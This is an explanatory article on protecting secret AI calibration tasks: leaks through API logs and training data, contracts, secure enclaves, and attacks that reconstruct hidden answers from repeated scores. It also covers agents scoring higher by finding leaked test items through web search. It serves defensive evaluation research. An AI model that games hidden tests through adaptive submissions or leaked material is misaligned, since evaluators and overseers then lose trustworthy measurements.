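# Keeping AI calibration tasks secret under repeated use

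## What are secret calibration tasks, and why do they lose value with use?

A calibration task is a test task for AI models whose result is already established. It is used to check evaluators (the companies, institutes and government offices that test AI models). Their scores depend on many choices, such as how to word the prompt, how long to let the model work and how to grade an answer. The first lesson listed from a joint pilot by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was that small differences in method can have a large effect on results. When two evaluators disagree about a model, calibration tasks can help to find out which one made a mistake. The check fails if the evaluator or the model has had the tasks beforehand, so the owner keeps them secret, but using a task always means showing it to someone.

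Suppose a public body wants to know whether three evaluators measure the same model correctly. It writes 100 programming tasks, carefully runs them on the model and finds that the model solves 50. It then sends the tasks to each evaluator without revealing that result. The evaluators report 52, 47 and 31. The first two are close enough, but the third evaluator's process has a fault, which the body can then look for. Perhaps a time limit cuts the model off, or a grader rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. Part of this arrangement already exists. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes three members of the same international network running the cybersecurity tests in a joint exercise. Laboratories take comparable tests, called proficiency tests, under the standard in iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 17043:2023*.

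The 50 is the reference value, the result that a competent evaluator should reproduce. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, distinguishes conventional reference values, which are known, from true ones, which are not. The 50 is a conventional value that one careful team got from one version of one model with one set of settings. If that team overlooked a better way of prompting, an evaluator who reports 58 may be right and the body wrong.

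The body sees the tasks, the answers and the reference value. The evaluators see the tasks, and the answers too if they do their own grading, but not the reference value. The model's developer can also see the tasks, because many models run only on their developer's servers and outsiders reach them through an API, an interface for sending requests. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that every request carries the full text of the task and that the developer may log it. An exposure is one occasion on which a model, a developer or an evaluator receives a secret task. A single round with three evaluators exposes each task at least six times, once to each evaluator and once in each evaluator's run of the model.

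Each party could benefit from knowing more than it should. An evaluator who knows that the reference value is 50 can keep adjusting until it gets 50. This can happen without fraud, because people who are debugging tend to stop when the number looks right. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under the network's new name, advises evaluators to compare early results with scores that developers or others have published. This catches gross errors, but matching a published score is weaker evidence that an evaluator measures correctly than matching a score it could not look up. Truong and colleagues note that developers gain attention and investment from a high rank and face a penalty for a poor grade on a safety test. A developer can also spoil the check by accident. If logged tasks end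 up in training data and the model now solves 70 instead of 50, all three evaluators will report about 70 and appear to be wrong. The test's owner can also have a stake in the results if it sells access or advice to the companies it tests.

### Task leakage, score leakage and saturation

Task leakage means that the text, answers or close copies of secret tasks reach a developer, model or evaluator under test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes experiments that gave questions from public test sets to base models, which have had only their first, general training. Some of the models answered and then continued through the test set, writing out further questions and correct answers that were not in the input. One model produced the next four programming problems in order, including the misspelling "examble". Because these tests were public, the experiments show what a model can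 do with tasks it has already seen, but they don't measure how often secret tasks leak.

A model can also be trained on close copies of hidden tasks without any leak. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that are easy for people and have been hard for machines, and its organisers keep some of the puzzles hidden. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, verify the solutions and train on the reasoning, repeating the process for up to millions of tasks. The hidden puzzles are then much less novel to the model. The Foundation believes that this has happened with the first two versions of the test, by accident or by design. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC-AGI's own code for turning numbers into colours in its reasoning, though the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the code. This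 is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC-like material, but it doesn't show that a hidden puzzle leaked, because the whole series uses the same code.

Score leakage can happen without anyone seeing a task. A holdout is data that people keep out of development so that it can give an unbiased check afterwards. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains that this check works only while the model is independent of the holdout. If a team changes a model and keeps the change because the holdout score went up, the model then depends on the holdout. Some of what the team keeps is real improvement and some is luck on those particular items, so over many rounds the score can keep rising after true performance has stopped improving. This is called adaptive overfitting, and score leakage is the information from the scores that makes it possible.

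The hidden part of the first ARC-AGI had this problem on a large scale. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that its 100 private tasks had stayed the same since 2019, through four competitions, and that participants had received on the order of 10,000 scores on them. Each score could reveal a little about the tasks. To address this, the organisers used two sets in the second version, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists as 120 tasks for the running leaderboard and another 120 for the final result. Calibration tasks could leak in the same way if the body lets evaluators resubmit until they pass.

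A test is saturated when it no longer separates the best systems, whether or not anything has leaked. This can happen quickly. Truong and colleagues note that language models saturated GLUE, a public test of language understanding from 2018, within a year of its launch.

Saturation can hide the faults that a check on evaluators is meant to find. A model that can easily solve 99 of 100 tasks will probably solve most of them even through a clumsy set-up, so the third evaluator's fault would go undetected. Unlike a leaderboard, the body can avoid this problem by running the check on an older model that still solves about half the tasks, provided that the developer keeps that model available and the fault doesn't affect only newer models.

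### How precisely 100 tasks can measure

A score on 100 tasks is an estimate, and the usual measure of its uncertainty is the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible tasks. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 100, the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so a score of 50 is compatible with values from about 40 to 60. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error falls to 0.5 points. Ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many tasks, which is a lot of work for anyone who writes secret tasks by hand.

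The 5-point figure is rough, and more likely too small than too large. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars of this type are usually much too narrow on small tests, and they recommend other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred tasks. The problem is clearest at extreme scores, where the formula gives an error of zero for a model that solves 100 out of 100 tasks. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

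Checking an evaluator is easier than estimating a model's ability. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across all similar questions. Checking an evaluator requires only benchmark accuracy. The three evaluators and the body all ran the same 100 tasks, so any luck in which tasks the body wrote affects them equally. The only chance differences left come from the model's variation from run to run.

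An example from Miller shows the size of the difference. The chance of success varies evenly from task to task between 0 and 1, so of the total variance of 1/4 per answer, 1/12 comes from the choice of tasks and 1/6 from the randomness of the runs. On a fixed set of 100 such tasks with an expected score of 50, a single run has a standard error of about 4 points, so a reported score of 47 is unremarkable, while 31 would be hard to explain by chance. If each evaluator averages ten runs, the standard error drops to 1.3 points. When the same set is used to estimate performance on fresh tasks, the standard error can't fall below about 2.9 points, however many runs are averaged. Repeating runs is therefore an easy way to make a check on evaluators more precise, but each run exposes the tasks again.

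### When a secret set is still informative

A secret set can reasonably be called informative for a model as long as the model's score on it stays within a stated tolerance of its score on fresh tasks built to the same specification and difficulty. If the tolerance is 5 points and a model scores 62 on the secret set but 50 on fresh tasks, the set is no longer informative for that model. For evaluators, the comparison is between their error on the secret set and their error on fresh tasks. An evaluator who has tuned its set-up to the secret tasks may come within a point of the reference value on those tasks but miss by 19 on new ones.

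The ARC organisers, Chollet and colleagues, have used a rule of this form. They counted a result as overfit if the scores on a hidden set of 100 tasks and a public set of 400 differed by more than 10 points. One leading 2024 entry scored 47.5% on the hidden set and 62.8% on the public one, a gap of more than two and a half standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap could come from overfitting, but an easier public set would also produce it, and the organisers had anecdotal evidence that their sets differed in difficulty for humans. Anyone who applies the rule therefore needs a parallel set, which is a second set of equal difficulty that nobody has yet seen, and has to show that the difficulty is equal.

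The tolerance also has to suit the size of the task sets. When scores are near 50%, the difference between scores on two sets of 100 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, so gaps of up to 14 points will turn up by chance. A body with sets of this size therefore cannot check a tolerance of 5 points. To keep chance gaps within 5 points 19 times out of 20, it would need about 770 tasks in each set.

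This definition doesn't cover saturation, since a model that scores 99 on both the secret set and fresh tasks satisfies it. The body has to check separately whether an evaluator's mistakes would still show in the scores.

### Comparison with physical reference materials

Laboratories check their instruments with reference materials, such as steel or fish tissue of established composition. Under the JCGM's *reference material* entry, these materials must be sufficiently homogeneous and stable, and laboratories can calibrate only with those that have an assigned value. A sample without an assigned value can still show whether measurements are consistent. Similarly, 100 secret tasks without a reference value would show whether the three evaluators agree, but not which is right.

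A steel reference standard runs out because every test consumes some of it. NIST's first batch of one such standard, a Bessemer steel with 0.1% carbon, dates from 1909, and the current batch is the eleventh (*Preparation and Availability of SRMs*, 2010). The batches meet the same specification but differ slightly in composition, so each has its own certificate, just as a parallel set of tasks would need its own reference value. Other materials decay, but Choquette (2025), in *NIST Policy with respect to SRM/RMs currently in use*, explains that NIST prints an expiry date only where instability might matter after a certain date. Otherwise, a material stored as instructed stays valid indefinitely unless NIST declares it expired because NIST can no longer support its values.

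A set of calibration tasks has the same text after a thousand runs, but other people's logs and training data may now contain it, and the owner cannot see them. Careful storage protects only the owner's own copy. NIST can count the bottles of a reference material left on its shelf, but the owner of a task set has no similar way to measure what remains secret. Steel reference materials also don't depend on secrecy, since printing the carbon content on a certificate for every customer to read does not change it.

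Even a steel sample stops being a useful check once a chemist has adjusted the instrument to it, because agreement with that sample then proves very little. The JCGM entry notes that in a given measurement the same material can serve for calibration or for quality assurance, but not for both. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has a similar rule for AI tests. Evaluators should adjust their prompts and settings on one part of the tasks, typically 70–80%, and report results from a separate, unseen part. In strict metrological terms, secret calibration tasks are therefore used for quality assurance rather than calibration.

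### Direct and borrowed evidence

No long-run study appears to have followed a secret calibration set for AI evaluators through years of use, which is unsurprising in a young field. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes measurement science as new to AI risk assessment, where methods still generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. In July, NIST (2026) announced a programme that tests volunteers' models on hidden data, but it is in its first phase and does not test evaluators.

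The direct evidence comes from models reciting leaked public tests and from the record of hidden test sets such as ARC-AGI's. Conclusions about evaluators are largely inferred from leaderboards, competitions, human exams and laboratory testing. Exams probably make secrecy look too easy because, as Truong and colleagues observe, a person leaves with only a limited memory of the questions, while an API call transmits the whole text. Competitions probably make score leakage look too dangerous. A body that checks three evaluators four times a year gives out twelve scores annually, and would need more than 800 years to reach ARC-AGI's 10,000 scores. In a scheme of that size, the tasks themselves are more likely to leak than information about them is to leak through scores.

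## How do secret tasks reach developers, and can that be prevented?

To run one of the body's 100 programming tasks, an evaluator's software adds instructions to the task and sends both to the developer's API. Encryption protects the request in transit, but the developer's servers must decrypt it before the model can process the text. The developer therefore receives the task in plain text, as Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals*.

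Developers commonly store requests for a while to trace faults and investigate misuse. Automatic filters flag some requests, and an employee may then read them. Safety tests are unusually likely to be flagged and read, because a question about nerve agents has the same wording whether an evaluator or a criminal sends it. Copies of the task may then be in a log, a backup and a reviewer's queue.

From there the task can enter training data. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can happen unintentionally. Developers of chat models repeatedly update them on users' conversations, and a conversation in which someone tests the model contains the test. Even public tests are hard to remove from this data, because evaluators add instructions to the tasks, shorten them or deliberately reword them, so a search for the original text misses them. With a secret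 set, the developer has no original text to search for unless the owner provides it.

A leaked task can help a model even if the answer didn't leak. Balloccu and colleagues cite an experiment by Shi and Lipani (2023) in which training a model on text from the relevant field, together with instructions, improved its performance although it never saw the correct answers. Sending only the questions therefore reduces the damage but doesn't rule it out.

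Tasks can also leak before the official test, when evaluators try out different wordings. This stage is often informal, and papers rarely report it. An engineer who pastes a failing task into a chatbot to ask what went wrong has exposed it to the chatbot's developer, regardless of the contract for the official test. An AI coding assistant with access to the task folder exposes the tasks to its developer in the same way.

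### What researchers sent to ChatGPT in its first year

Balloccu and colleagues tried to count how much test material had gone to OpenAI in this way. They found 255 papers from between late November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and early October 2023, of which 212 had evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to train on conversations from the ChatGPT website but excluded data sent through the API. Of the 212 papers, 90 (about 42%) had used the website, and together they had exposed about 4.7 million items from 263 datasets. None of the papers indicated that its authors had opted out of training.

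The count covers the data OpenAI was free to train on, which may be much more than it used. The count is also rough. It generally includes the whole dataset when a paper did not report how much was sent, which can make the total too high. It includes only the largest amount when several papers reported sending different amounts of the same dataset, which can make the total too low. About 94% of the items came from datasets that the papers used whole, without separating test items from training items, and about 6% came from portions that the papers identified as test or development data.

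Use of the website fell quickly after OpenAI opened the API on 1 March 2023. Some researchers were still using the website that September, several of them because it was free. This part of the problem was largely habit, and evaluators today can avoid it by using an API whose terms rule out training on submitted data.

Nobody appears to have repeated the count for later models. Newer work has measured contamination in the models themselves, mostly with public tests. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and others (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models they examined, and Schaeffer and others (2026), who found that contamination inflates scores more in larger models. Neither study measured how often secret sets leak. The effect of model size is still a problem for owners of secret sets, because a leak that barely changed the scores of an older, smaller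 model could distort those of its successor.

### Leaks that need no log

A developer may also get the tasks by agreement. FrontierMath is a collection of hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI keeps largely unpublished. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a record score on it for its o3 model. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the test's creation and had access to a large part of the problems and solutions, and that some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known this. In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was keeping back a separate set that OpenAI had not seen, to check scores.

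No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had to rely on its word. A promise not to train on problems also does not stop a developer from using them to choose between versions of a model, so the separate set was the real safeguard. The ARC Prize Foundation is stricter. Under its *Official Testing Policy*, sponsors, including AI labs, get no privileged access to the hidden sets, and staff with a personal interest in a lab take no part in decisions about testing it.

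Other companies can receive the tasks too. Many evaluators use a second model to grade answers. If it runs on another company's servers, that company receives the task, the answer under test and often the correct answer. Balloccu and colleagues found several papers in which researchers had sent correct answers to ChatGPT, either for grading or as worked examples, and they consider this the worst form of leak. Companies that rent out computers can also receive tasks. Most competitive entries to ARC's community leaderboard need rented computers, so when ARC Prize verifies an entry on hidden tasks, it first checks that the code does not log sensitive information or call unknown APIs.

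Evaluators sometimes publish transcripts, the full records of what a model received and wrote, so that others can check their work. A transcript can reveal a secret task even after the question is deleted, because models often restate a problem before they solve it. ARC Prize publishes model outputs and task-by-task scores for its public results. An owner who wants the same openness without exposing secret tasks can publish transcripts from a practice set instead.

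Agents, which are models that can take actions such as running programs or searching the web, may also leak a task by typing part of it into a search engine when they are stuck. The test set-up in *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) sent searches to Google through an intermediary and used another service to fetch the pages, so fragments of a task could reach three companies in addition to the model's developer. ARC Prize keeps web search switched off because it could leak hidden tasks.

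Search can also leak tasks in the other direction, when an agent finds test material that somebody has posted. Pang and colleagues measured this on published tests of web research. They flagged a run only if the agent's searches or page requests pointed to test-related sites and a second model confirmed that the retrieved text closely matched the question. Across five openly available models, they flagged between 2.1% and 11.2% of runs. The model with the highest share got 91.6% of its flagged questions right, but only 46.5% after the researchers blocked the sites. Its overall score fell from 63.4% to 58.3%.

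Agents with web search can't find tasks that are still secret, but if one evaluator posts a transcript by mistake, any of these agents can use it that same day, including those built on older models. Without web search, a leak matters only after a developer has trained a new model on the leaked text, which takes months and leaves older models unaffected.

### The odds of staying secret

No public figure seems to exist for how often a request that should have vanished stays in a developer's systems. As an illustration, assume a 2% chance of this in each session, where a session is one evaluator's run of the full set on one developer's servers. If sessions are independent, the chance that the developer has retained nothing after n sessions is

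0.98ⁿ

This falls to a half when n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.98, which is about 34. The body with three evaluators and four rounds a year would get there in just under three years. The result depends heavily on the assumed 2%:

| Assumed chance of retention per session | Sessions until the odds are even | Chance of secrecy after 12 sessions | Chance of secrecy after 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 99% | 90% |
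| 1% | 69 | 89% | 37% |
| 2% | 34 | 78% | 13% |
| 10% | 7 | 28% | under 0.01% |

Every session sends all 100 tasks, so after 34 sessions the body has lost either none of them or all of them, and it probably doesn't know which. If it instead sent 10 tasks chosen at random each session, each task would have gone out three or four times on average after 34 sessions, and the chance that the developer had retained any particular task would be about 7%. The body could then expect to lose about seven of the 100 tasks.

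It would lose precision as a result. On the assumptions used earlier, a single run has a standard error of about 4 points with 100 tasks and about 13 points with 10. With 10 tasks, the third evaluator's score of 31, against an expected 50, would no longer be distinguishable from chance variation. Averaging over several sessions would restore the precision, but it would require sending out more tasks.

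The assumption that sessions are independent may matter more than the 2% figure. Some leaks are separate accidents, such as a debugging log left on by mistake, and the risk of these accumulates over sessions as in the table. Others come from the way a developer has built its systems. If there is a 2% chance that a developer stores everything and a 98% chance that it stores nothing, the chance of secrecy drops to 98% in the first session and is still 98% after the hundredth. Further sessions with that developer then add no risk, but each additional developer does. This is a reason to run calibration tasks on the models of one or two developers whose arrangements the body has examined closely, instead of spreading the tasks across the industry.

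The table is also pessimistic in one respect. A retained copy does no harm until someone reads it or trains on it, and many logs probably expire before either happens.

### Contracts for zero data retention

The usual protection is a contract in which the developer agrees to delete each request once the model has answered it. ARC Prize requires this agreement, known as zero data retention, from every provider it tests. It still calls the set it sends them "semi-private" because it acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time. It limits how many models it tests, partly to reduce exposure, and gives only a few trusted parties access to a separate set, which it uses in its competition.

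Zero retention is a stronger promise than the one in OpenAI's 2023 policy, under which the company promised only not to train on API data. If a company keeps requests, even without training on them, another team may later reuse the logs without knowing what they contain. Exceptions to zero retention also matter for safety tests. If a contract lets the developer keep requests flagged by its misuse filters, the promise may not cover the very tasks the owner most wants to protect.

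Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, an announcement by Google, write that zero logging and strict contracts "have long kept external test prompts confidential". *Double Blind Evals*, which all three co-wrote with others, warns that both could fail to prevent accidental leaks into training data. The two statements are compatible if no leak has happened yet, but an evaluator cannot confirm that, because it cannot search the developer's systems and a breach may never be discovered.

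The contracts are still useful because they give a developer a legal reason to set up its systems properly, and they cost far less than the technical alternatives. They may be enough for a small calibration programme that can afford to replace its tasks.

### Running the model on the evaluator's own machines

If the evaluator has a copy of the model, it can run the tests without sending the tasks to anyone else. This is easy when the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. The evaluator can download them and run the tests on its own machine, offline if it likes.

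Developers of proprietary models rarely agree to give evaluators their weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) gives two reasons: training the most advanced models cost on the order of tens of millions of dollars, and governments and developers increasingly treat the security of weights as a matter of national security. Some evaluators get access to weights for special purposes, such as examining a model's internal activity, but Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a developer handed over the unprotected weights of a frontier model just to keep a test secret.

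A body that checks evaluators could keep developers out of the process by picking a suitable model with published weights and having each evaluator run it offline. The model doesn't need to be one of the newest. If it came out before anyone wrote the tasks, it can't have trained on them, and because the downloaded copy never changes, the reference value doesn't go out of date when a company withdraws or updates its model. This would test the evaluator's prompts, time limits and grading, where many faults are likely to be, but it would not reveal faults in how the evaluator handles a particular company's API.

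### How a secure enclave works

When the test has to use a proprietary model, a secure enclave can keep both the tasks and the weights hidden. An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the cloud company that owns the machine can't read it. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them, which it uses to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature comes from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops.

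Encrypted memory doesn't protect the tasks if the software inside the enclave sends them out, so the evaluator has to check what that software is, a process called attestation. While the enclave starts up, it computes a hash of each layer of software, from the firmware to the application. A hash is a short code that changes if even one character of the software changes. The chip signs a report of these hashes, and the evaluator compares them with the hashes of software that it or someone it trusts has inspected. The evaluator also supplies a random number that the signed report must include, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The evaluator uploads its tasks only if the hashes and the random number match.

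The comparison is of little use unless outsiders can build the same software from public source code and get exactly the same hash. Otherwise they learn that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one. Even then, Trask and colleagues do not claim that the system removes the need for trust. The cloud company and the chip manufacturer could defeat it together, and outsiders cannot inspect the lowest layers of the chip's software.

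A model test is more complicated because both sides have secret code. The developer may not want to reveal exactly how its software runs the model, and the evaluator can hardly approve code that it is not allowed to read. Trask and colleagues propose a solution that relies on even secret code being made of ordinary small operations, such as adding two tables of numbers. The developer can black out the sensitive parts if a program confirms that the hidden code uses only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network.

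OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a first small trial in 2024. OpenMined is a non-profit that develops PySyft, a program that lets organisations compute on each other's data without seeing it. For the trial, OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute and used an enclave on an Nvidia H100, a processor for running large models. GPT-2, an openly available model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's own, and the test was five rows from a public biology dataset. Because neither the model nor the data was secret, the trial could show that the parts worked together, but not that two organisations would trust the system with material they cared about.

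### The double-blind pilot of 2026

On 27 August 2026, Google announced a test with real secrets. Two evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety test by the industry consortium MLCommons. These prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular.

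Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in these steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, while the evaluator prepares its prompts and its own code.
2. One of them starts the enclave on a cloud service. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Both ask the enclave for its signed hashes and check them.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the test to develop against.
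5. Both upload their real material through encrypted connections.
6. Each reviews the other's code, with any permitted redactions, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side they have agreed on. It then shuts down.

In the pilot, the enclave ran in Google's Confidential Space service on a machine with one H100, and PySyft handled the uploads and approvals. AVERI encrypted its prompts, decrypted the model's outputs and had its own staff grade them, so it sent nothing to an outside grading model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or responses, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

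The pilot did not meet every condition of the design. Google's software for running Gemini includes proprietary components, and replacing them all with open ones would have been too much work. AVERI accepted that it therefore could not inspect all the code or confirm that the hidden parts used only approved operations. Outsiders also can't reproduce the exact build of the enclave's operating system, because building it requires private signing keys, although the source code is open and Google publishes the expected hashes. Google's own services sign and verify the attestation report.

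These gaps matter more because the cloud company was Google, the company from which the evaluators were hiding their prompts. An enclave protects its users on the assumption that the cloud company won't conspire with the chip manufacturer. But to read the prompts, Google would have had to get around hardware made by Intel and Nvidia, or hide something in the code that AVERI could not inspect, and nothing suggests that it did either. The pilot still gave much better protection than an ordinary API call. A stricter version would put Google's model on another company's cloud and have a third party verify the attestation.

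Hardware can also have flaws. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a prototype of a similar system on Amazon's cloud, cites several published attacks on enclaves, including some that infer secrets from side effects of a computation. Evaluators can refuse to use enclaves with outdated software, since the attestation report shows the version. This protects future sessions, but not tasks that an attacker has already copied.

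Trask and colleagues, citing Nvidia engineers, put the slowdown from using enclaves at less than 5%. They say that most of the effort now goes into legal agreements and code review. Scale is a larger problem than the slowdown, because the biggest models need many processors working together, and enclaves that span a whole cluster are still a plan for future work.

### What enclaves leave open

An enclave does nothing about copies that already exist, so it is most useful when the owner uses it from the first session. MLCommons therefore took the prompts for its pilot from a reserve that no model had ever processed, written by suppliers under strict non-disclosure terms. An owner who has sent tasks through ordinary APIs for two years could prevent further leaks by moving them into an enclave, but would still not know whether they had already leaked.

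Agent tasks often don't suit the enclave, because many require a web search or a download, and the enclave keeps data in by removing remote logins and blocking or tightly limiting outgoing messages. An evaluator could copy the necessary files into the enclave beforehand. This is practical for a programming task that needs ten known software packages, but much less so for a research task where nobody can predict which pages the agent will need.

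The pilot also hid the prompts only from the developer. AVERI held the keys and its staff read the outputs. That is reasonable when the model is under test, but if the body used the same arrangement to check AVERI's work, AVERI would have access to the tasks.

Even a perfect enclave cannot stop score leakage, because the test is useless unless the enclave releases a result.

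## How can scores alone give a hidden test away?

Suppose an owner has 100 yes-or-no tasks that have never leaked. Developers upload sheets of 100 answers, and the owner replies with the percentage correct. A developer who knows nothing about the tasks can only guess, so its true ability is 50%. But it can reach a reported score of about 79% by submitting 100 sheets of random guesses and using their scores to combine them into a new sheet. The gap between reported score and true ability depends mainly on whether the developer uses earlier scores to choose its later answers.

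### Submissions fixed in advance

Say the developer writes k answer sheets before it receives any score. Each score on n tasks will differ somewhat from the sheet's true ability, which is the score it could expect across all tasks of the same type. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on leaderboards for machine learning competitions, give the standard bound on these errors. The chance that at least one of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most

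2k · exp(−2ε²n)

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives √(ln(40k)/(2n)). The error therefore grows very slowly with k, like √(log k / n). With 100 tasks, the bound is about 14 points for one sheet, 20 points for 100 sheets and 25 points for 10,000.

These errors matter most when somebody picks the luckiest sheet. The score of a random sheet has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 100 random sheets should score about 62.5%. A developer who tries many versions and announces only the best gets an inflated score in the same way, even without intending to cheat. An owner who knows the number of attempts can allow for this.

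### A majority vote of random guesses

Keeping only the best sheet wastes the information in the other 99 scores. Blum and Hardt describe a simple way to use it, which works slightly better in this variant:

1. Fill in k answer sheets at random and submit them.
2. On every sheet that scores below half, change each yes to no and each no to yes. A score of 46% becomes 54%.
3. For each task, take the answer that most of the sheets now give, and submit the result.

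The flipping in the second step makes every sheet slightly better than chance. On n tasks, a random sheet's score has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, and a normal variable lies on average about 0.8 standard deviations from its mean. So after flipping, the average sheet gets a fraction 1/2 + 0.4/√n of the tasks right. With 100 tasks, this is 54%.

Now take a single task. Each of the k sheets votes on it and is right with probability 1/2 + 0.4/√n. The votes are independent because the developer filled in the sheets independently. On average, the number of correct votes exceeds half by 0.4k/√n, and its standard deviation is about √k/2. The chance that the majority is right is therefore about

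Φ((0.4k/√n) / (√k/2)) = Φ(0.8 · √(k/n))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Since this holds for every task, it is also the expected score of the final sheet. With k = n = 100, it is Φ(0.8), or about 79%. On fresh tasks the developer would still be guessing and would get 50%.

While k is small compared with n, the gain over 50% is roughly proportional to √(k/n). For 100 tasks, the two strategies compare as follows:

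| Scores received | Best single random sheet | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 60% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 99% |

The number of scores the developer needs grows in proportion to the number of tasks. With 10,000 tasks, 100 scores would take the vote to only 53%, and the developer would need 10,000 scores to reach 79%.

Blum and Hardt's version discards the low-scoring sheets instead of flipping them, and would score about 71% in the example. They simulated it on 12,000 random yes-or-no labels, and the leaderboard used 4,000 of them. The final submission scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but only at chance on the other 8,000.

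Only the last submission in this procedure depends on any score. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) points out that, in general, one such step is enough to break the guarantee that holds for submissions fixed in advance. The number of submissions that n tasks can score accurately grows exponentially with n if the submissions are fixed in advance, but only in proportion to n if a submission can depend on earlier scores and the owner reports plain averages.

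The developer doesn't need to see the tasks even when it has to submit a model instead of a list of answers. It can add a short program that turns the text of any task into an arbitrary yes or no and always gives the same answer for the same text. A hundred different programs of this kind serve the same purpose as a hundred random answer sheets.

Few developers would submit random guesses, but they commonly try variants, keep what scores well and combine the results. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) analyse a weighted form of the vote in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, and note that its output resembles that of common methods for combining models. A team could therefore do something similar without meaning to attack the test.

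### What makes the effect weaker

Yes-or-no tasks are the easiest to exploit, because a wrong answer reveals the right one. With ten options, a wrong answer rules out only one. Feldman and colleagues show that for a developer with no prior knowledge, the number of scores needed to reach a given error grows at least in proportion to the number of options, leaving aside logarithmic factors.

Random guessing doesn't work when answers are open-ended. A program made of random characters solves no programming task, and a developer learns nothing by combining a hundred scores of zero. The 10,000 scores on ARC-AGI's 100 private tasks also did less damage than the formula suggests, because each answer is a whole grid of coloured squares, which a random guess almost never matches.

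But a developer rarely starts from random guesses. Suppose it has two versions of a model that each solve 50 of the body's 100 programming tasks. Both solve the same 30, and each solves 20 that the other does not. The developer writes a program that sends each task to one version or the other by an arbitrary rule, and submits 100 such mixtures. Their scores differ only because of the 40 tasks that just one version solves, so the formula applies with n = 40. The developer can use the vote to choose the right version for about 90% of those tasks. The final mixture then scores about 66, although it would still solve only half of a fresh set. The example assumes that each version gives the same answers every time. Variation between runs would add noise to the scores and reduce the gain.

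Feldman and colleagues tried this type of attack on ImageNet, an image recognition test with 50,000 images and 1,000 possible labels. They started from a standard model that was right about 75% of the time. Their best attack concentrated on the labels the model ranked as most likely, which made the problem more like a yes-or-no test. With 5,000 scores, it raised accuracy by about 3 points. On 50,000 yes-or-no tasks, a guesser would gain about 10 points from the same number of scores. The attack took some ingenuity, and the researchers think a well-meaning developer is less likely to stumble on it.

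Rounding the scores gives little protection. The majority vote uses only whether each sheet scored above or below half, so the 79% would stay the same if the owner replied with just "above" or "below". Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works on a test of n tasks if the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√n, which is 10 percentage points for 100 tasks. At the time, Kaggle, a company that runs machine learning competitions, rounded scores to five decimal places, which would hinder the attack only on a test with more than ten billion tasks.

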